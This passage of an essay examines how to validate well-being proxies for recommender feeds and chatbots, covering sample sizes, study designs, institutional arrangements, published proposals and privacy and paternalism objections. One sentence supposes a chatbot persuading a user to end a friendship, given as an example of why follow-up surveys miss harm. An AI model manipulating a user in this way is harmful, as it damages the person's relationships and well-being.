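For one person, direct validation is practically impossible. Suppose one feed would leave Ana 0.2 points happier than another, and the random error in each of her happiness ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point. To detect the difference, she would need to give about 390 ratings under each feed. Even with one rating every day, that would take more than two years, and real changes in her life would add to the noise.

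### A study that could settle it

A study large enough to validate a proxy against well-being would treat each ranking change as one observation and test many of them. Suppose the video service tests 100 changes whose true effects on well-being have a standard deviation of 0.01. With 20,000 answers in each arm, half the variance in the estimated effects would come from true differences between the changes. If the service ran 25 tests at a time and assigned every user to each of them independently, the same 40,000 answers could serve all 25. Testing all 100 changes would then take four rounds, 160,000 answers and, at a 2% response rate, eight million invitations. A service with ten million users could do this, but it would have to collect eight times as many answers per quarter as the video service does now, for at least a year. The changes would also have to not interfere with one another.

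Each round should last at least three months, to give users time to adjust. The service would measure well-being before and after, and log every candidate proxy throughout. It should estimate the proxies' effects from users outside the survey sample, to avoid shared noise.

The service would then build its proxy using 50 of the changes, publish its predictions for the other 50 and compare them with the survey results. If the proxy's true correlation with well-being across changes was 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.42, with a standard error of roughly 0.14, which is enough to distinguish a useful proxy from a worthless one. Some of the held-back changes should be of a different kind from those used to build the proxy, such as new notifications if it was built on changes to the feed.

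Testing bolder changes would require far fewer answers. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.01, the service would need only a ninth as many. But a proxy validated on large changes might not work for the small ones that companies usually make.

Passing this test would justify using the proxy to choose one feed for everybody. To justify personalising the choice, the service would have to randomly assign users to either the feed chosen for them using the proxy or the feed that works best on average, then compare their well-being. The gain from personalising may be tiny. In the earlier example, ten feeds have effects on a user with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, 20% of the variation is common to everybody, and a personal signal correlates at 0.3 with the rest. Personalising would then add about 0.011 points, and detecting that would take around half a million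 survey answers per arm. The service could reduce this by surveying only users for whom the two choices differ. If they differed for half of users, it would need about a quarter as many answers.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the sample. Denton and colleagues divide well-being into cognitive, social, emotional and identity-related parts, and cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined after early productivity gains from AI. A mood survey might have missed that decline. Studies of recommenders should likewise measure sleep and time with friends as well as mood, because people could feel fine while losing either.

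Parts of this design already exist. The plan in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* covered well-being, experiences on each platform, short surveys in the feed, time spent and retention, all for the same users. It also proposed showing the in-feed surveys to only half of the participants, to check whether being asked affected their other answers. The Challenge lacked enough ranking changes with measurable effects. Its organisers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they will anonymise and release the data. Other researchers could then see which of the 84 million recorded actions correlate with changes in well-being, though five algorithms are far too few to test a proxy across experiments.

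### Who should run it

Platforms have the users, the logs and the ability to change the ranking, but little commercial reason to publish a finding that their product makes people unhappy. One model is the 2020 election study, in which Meta's researchers worked with unpaid academics who had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

Independent platforms avoid that conflict of interest but are much smaller. POPROX, the academic news service, lets outside teams run experiments on its subscribers without recruiting their own participants. Some members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, where users could choose among feeds. Researchers could use such services to test methods and surveys well before the services have enough users to detect small effects.

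The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy proposal *Long-Term User Value* (2025) would have platforms optimise for users' considered, forward-looking preferences. The settings users choose would count as the best evidence of those preferences. Without such settings, a platform could use the accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, or predict everyone else's answers. Every prediction would need support from preferences users had expressed, not just from their behaviour. Outside surveys would measure how many users regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

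This approach is more practical than waiting for a validated measure of well-being, and regret is a useful warning sign. But a regret survey checks the platform as a whole and doesn't show whether its predictions are right for each user. People may also endorse habits that are bad for them. The proposal acknowledges that only a fraction of users change their settings, and research offers little guidance on how to use those settings. When Higley and colleagues built POPROX, they found no news recommendation papers that used readers' declared interests.

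A proposal for chatbots comes closer to the validation that recommenders lack. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users who opted in would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Companies would use the answers first for evaluation, and for training only where the answers had been validated.

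The paper describes three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's perspective. A more expensive one predicts the eventual outcome from the early part of a conversation, much as a surrogate index does. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how they turned out for the user. Anderson and colleagues recognise that even the cheap scores need checking against outcomes that matter.

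The order they propose is sensible, because a measure that nobody has trained on remains an independent check. But a follow-up answer is also a proxy. If a chatbot persuades someone to end a friendship, that person may report no regret two weeks later. Researchers would therefore still have to compare the answers with later well-being in a randomised experiment.

### Should platforms infer well-being at all?

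Some people would object even to a proxy that passed every test. A company could use its estimates of people's well-being to sell adverts, or lose them in a data breach. It would also be acting on its own idea of a good life, though cultures disagree about well-being, as Docherty and Biega point out.

Anderson and colleagues answer the privacy concern by limiting collection to a small amount of data from people who opt in. They add that the usual alternative, maximising engagement, is worse in one respect because it already affects people's lives without anyone measuring the results. They respond to the paternalism concern by saying users should choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

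Consent protects the privacy of only those who take part. A company can train a model on the answers of 50,000 volunteers and then apply it to ten million people who never agreed. To avoid this, it would have to run the model only for people who had turned it on. It would then have much less evidence about everyone else, and volunteers differ from other users. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the Facebook experiment, and they were more liberal and more politically active than other users.

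The objection is weaker against measuring averages. To find out whether autoplay harms its users, the video service needs a random survey and an A/B test, not inferences about Ana. It could then turn autoplay off by default or offer her a bedtime limit that she sets herself. The service would have a reason to ask Ana for more information only if people responded to autoplay in opposite ways, and she could refuse.
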